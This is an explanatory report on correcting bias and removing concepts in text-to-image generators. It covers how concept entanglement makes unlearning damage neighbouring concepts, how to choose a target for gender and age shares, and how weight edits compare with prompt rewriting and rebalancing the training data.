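Concepts that appear in similar pictures and captions share many weights in the trained model, so changing one can change the others. Mansi and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to move two sexual terms closer to "nudity", so that another method could remove them all together. Four related terms that weren't included in this training also moved closer to "nudity". For one of them, "shirtless", the share of pictures that a program flagged as nudity rose from 40% to 60% before any removal. In the same way, an edit to "nurse" could change "midwife", for better or worse.

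The most detailed measurements come from research on unlearning, which tries to stop a generator from drawing one concept while preserving the rest. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured how entangled a concept is with its neighbours, such as "horse" with "donkey" and "foal":

1. They ran many prompts for each concept through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the activity of one layer halfway through denoising. Each prompt gave one point in a space with many dimensions.
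2. From ten related candidates, they kept as neighbours those whose average point was close to the target's.
3. They calculated the median distance between the target's own points.
4. They counted how many of the target's points had a neighbour's point within that distance.

For "horse", 81% of the points did, so its entanglement is 0.81. Adding more neighbours hardly changed the result.

The study, published in September 2026, compared these values with the damage from 13 unlearning methods. The most aggressive, STEREO, almost always stopped the model from drawing the target, but it also damaged the neighbours. The last column gives the model's success at drawing them afterwards, on a scale where the original model scores 100:

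| Removed concept | Entanglement | Success with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2 |

After "dog" was removed, the model could hardly draw a puppy or a labrador. Success didn't fall in proportion to entanglement, since "castle" and "cat" had similar results despite very different entanglement values. Changes inside the network followed entanglement more closely. "Dog" is 3.3 times as entangled as "castle", and removing it shifted the neighbours' points 3.4 times as far.

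Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the damage:

average shift of other concepts ≥ entanglement × (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability, for any prompt, that the removed concept still appears, and L is the most this probability can change per unit of shift. Reducing the probability to ε requires moving the concept's points by at least (1 − ε) / L, which also moves other concepts that share the region. The entanglement score measures how much of the dog region other concepts share, not how many of their prompts fall inside it, so the proof needs an extra assumption. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the formula.

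Averaged over the five concepts, none of the 13 methods both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures and kept the neighbours' score above 80. Gentler methods did less damage, but indirect prompts could still produce the concept. For example, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack could still produce a horse. In another test of four methods on five other concepts, including snakes and cars, the neighbours' average score fell only from 65 to 59 as entanglement rose, a much weaker effect than with STEREO.

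The study covers objects, not occupations or groups of people. Correcting a gender skew should also require a smaller change than removing a concept, so it may do less damage. Still, the results are a good reason to test "doctor" and "midwife" after editing "nurse".

### What should the target be?

Every correction needs a target, and Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend the one they choose.

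The case for equal shares is that the prompt "a doctor" gives no reason to prefer either gender, and that equal shares don't carry past discrimination into new pictures. But equal shares don't reflect real differences between groups, and they depend on how people are grouped. CO-ALIGN's target gives young, adult and old people a third each, so a third of its firefighters would be old. Meeting a gender target can also hide other problems, such as when half the doctors are women but all of those women are young.

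Matching real-world shares makes pictures more accurate, which matters when they are supposed to show what a workforce looks like. But it is difficult to choose which country and year to match, and a faithful copy repeats existing inequalities. A small set of pictures can exaggerate those inequalities. If 5.8% of generated pilots are women, a user who makes four pictures of a pilot has a 79% chance of seeing only men.

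Friedrich and colleagues would let users set the shares themselves. An advertiser might want equal numbers, while a historian might want the actual ones. Users would also regain some control from the few companies that build these models. But the team acknowledges that a user could choose to strengthen a stereotype. Someone also still has to set the default for people who never change it.

In 2025, OpenAI aimed for variety without calling any balance correct, and let users specify anything else in the prompt or their settings. This avoids imposing one company's view of the right balance. But "variety" can mean very little under OpenAI's measure, which counted a prompt as varied if 20 pictures included at least one person of a different gender from the rest, so 19 men and one woman would pass. Even by that standard, GPT-4o's generator drew only one gender for 54% of OpenAI's prompts about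 individuals.

OpenAI eventually wants to adapt the defaults to the user's location. Hammad and Sowah may have seen an early form of this in Emu, which they used through WhatsApp. When they used a Pakistani phone number to ask for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the pictures contained a Ghanaian flag. This is useful if the user wants a local politician, but the prompt didn't mention a country.

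The best target depends on what the pictures are for, but any target needs a stated margin of error so that people can tell whether a correction has failed. Smith and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable range in advance and allowing for uncertainty. If the range were 45 to 55% women, a result of 52% from 500 images would not pass, because the true share could be as high as 56%.

### Compared with changing the data

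Later corrections are usually cheaper than changing the training data, but they differ in which prompts they reach:

| Correction | Cost | Concepts it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A language model's work on each request | Any that the language model recognizes |
| Fair Diffusion | Extra calculations at each step | Those in the lookup table |
| CO-ALIGN | About three hours of training | The chosen ones and, less predictably, their neighbours |
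| Balancing the data | Training or fine-tuning the generator | The balanced ones and perhaps related ones |

If each occupation needed its own CO-ALIGN run, correcting 150 occupations would take about 19 days on one chip. The method would also need changes to work on newer generators, because the researchers designed and tested it only for Stable Diffusion 1.5's architecture.

The differences matter most for prompts that nobody anticipated. If a user asks for "someone taking a patient's blood pressure", a lookup table that contains only "nurse" has no effect. A language model can detect that the prompt leaves gender open, but it may also add variety where it doesn't belong, as with historical figures. An edit to "nurse" helps only if the image generator represents the prompt and "nurse" similarly. Balanced training pictures of nurses probably include men taking blood pressure, so that correction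 may carry over, although the rebalancing experiments didn't test such descriptions.

Changing the data or editing the weights corrects the model itself. This matters for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's prompt rewriter.

Smith and colleagues want corrections to be tested on unseen concepts and for side effects, as well as for bias, image quality and how well the images match the prompt. Testing CO-ALIGN this way would mean editing "nurse" and then counting the women and men in generated images of midwives, paramedics and people taking blood pressure.
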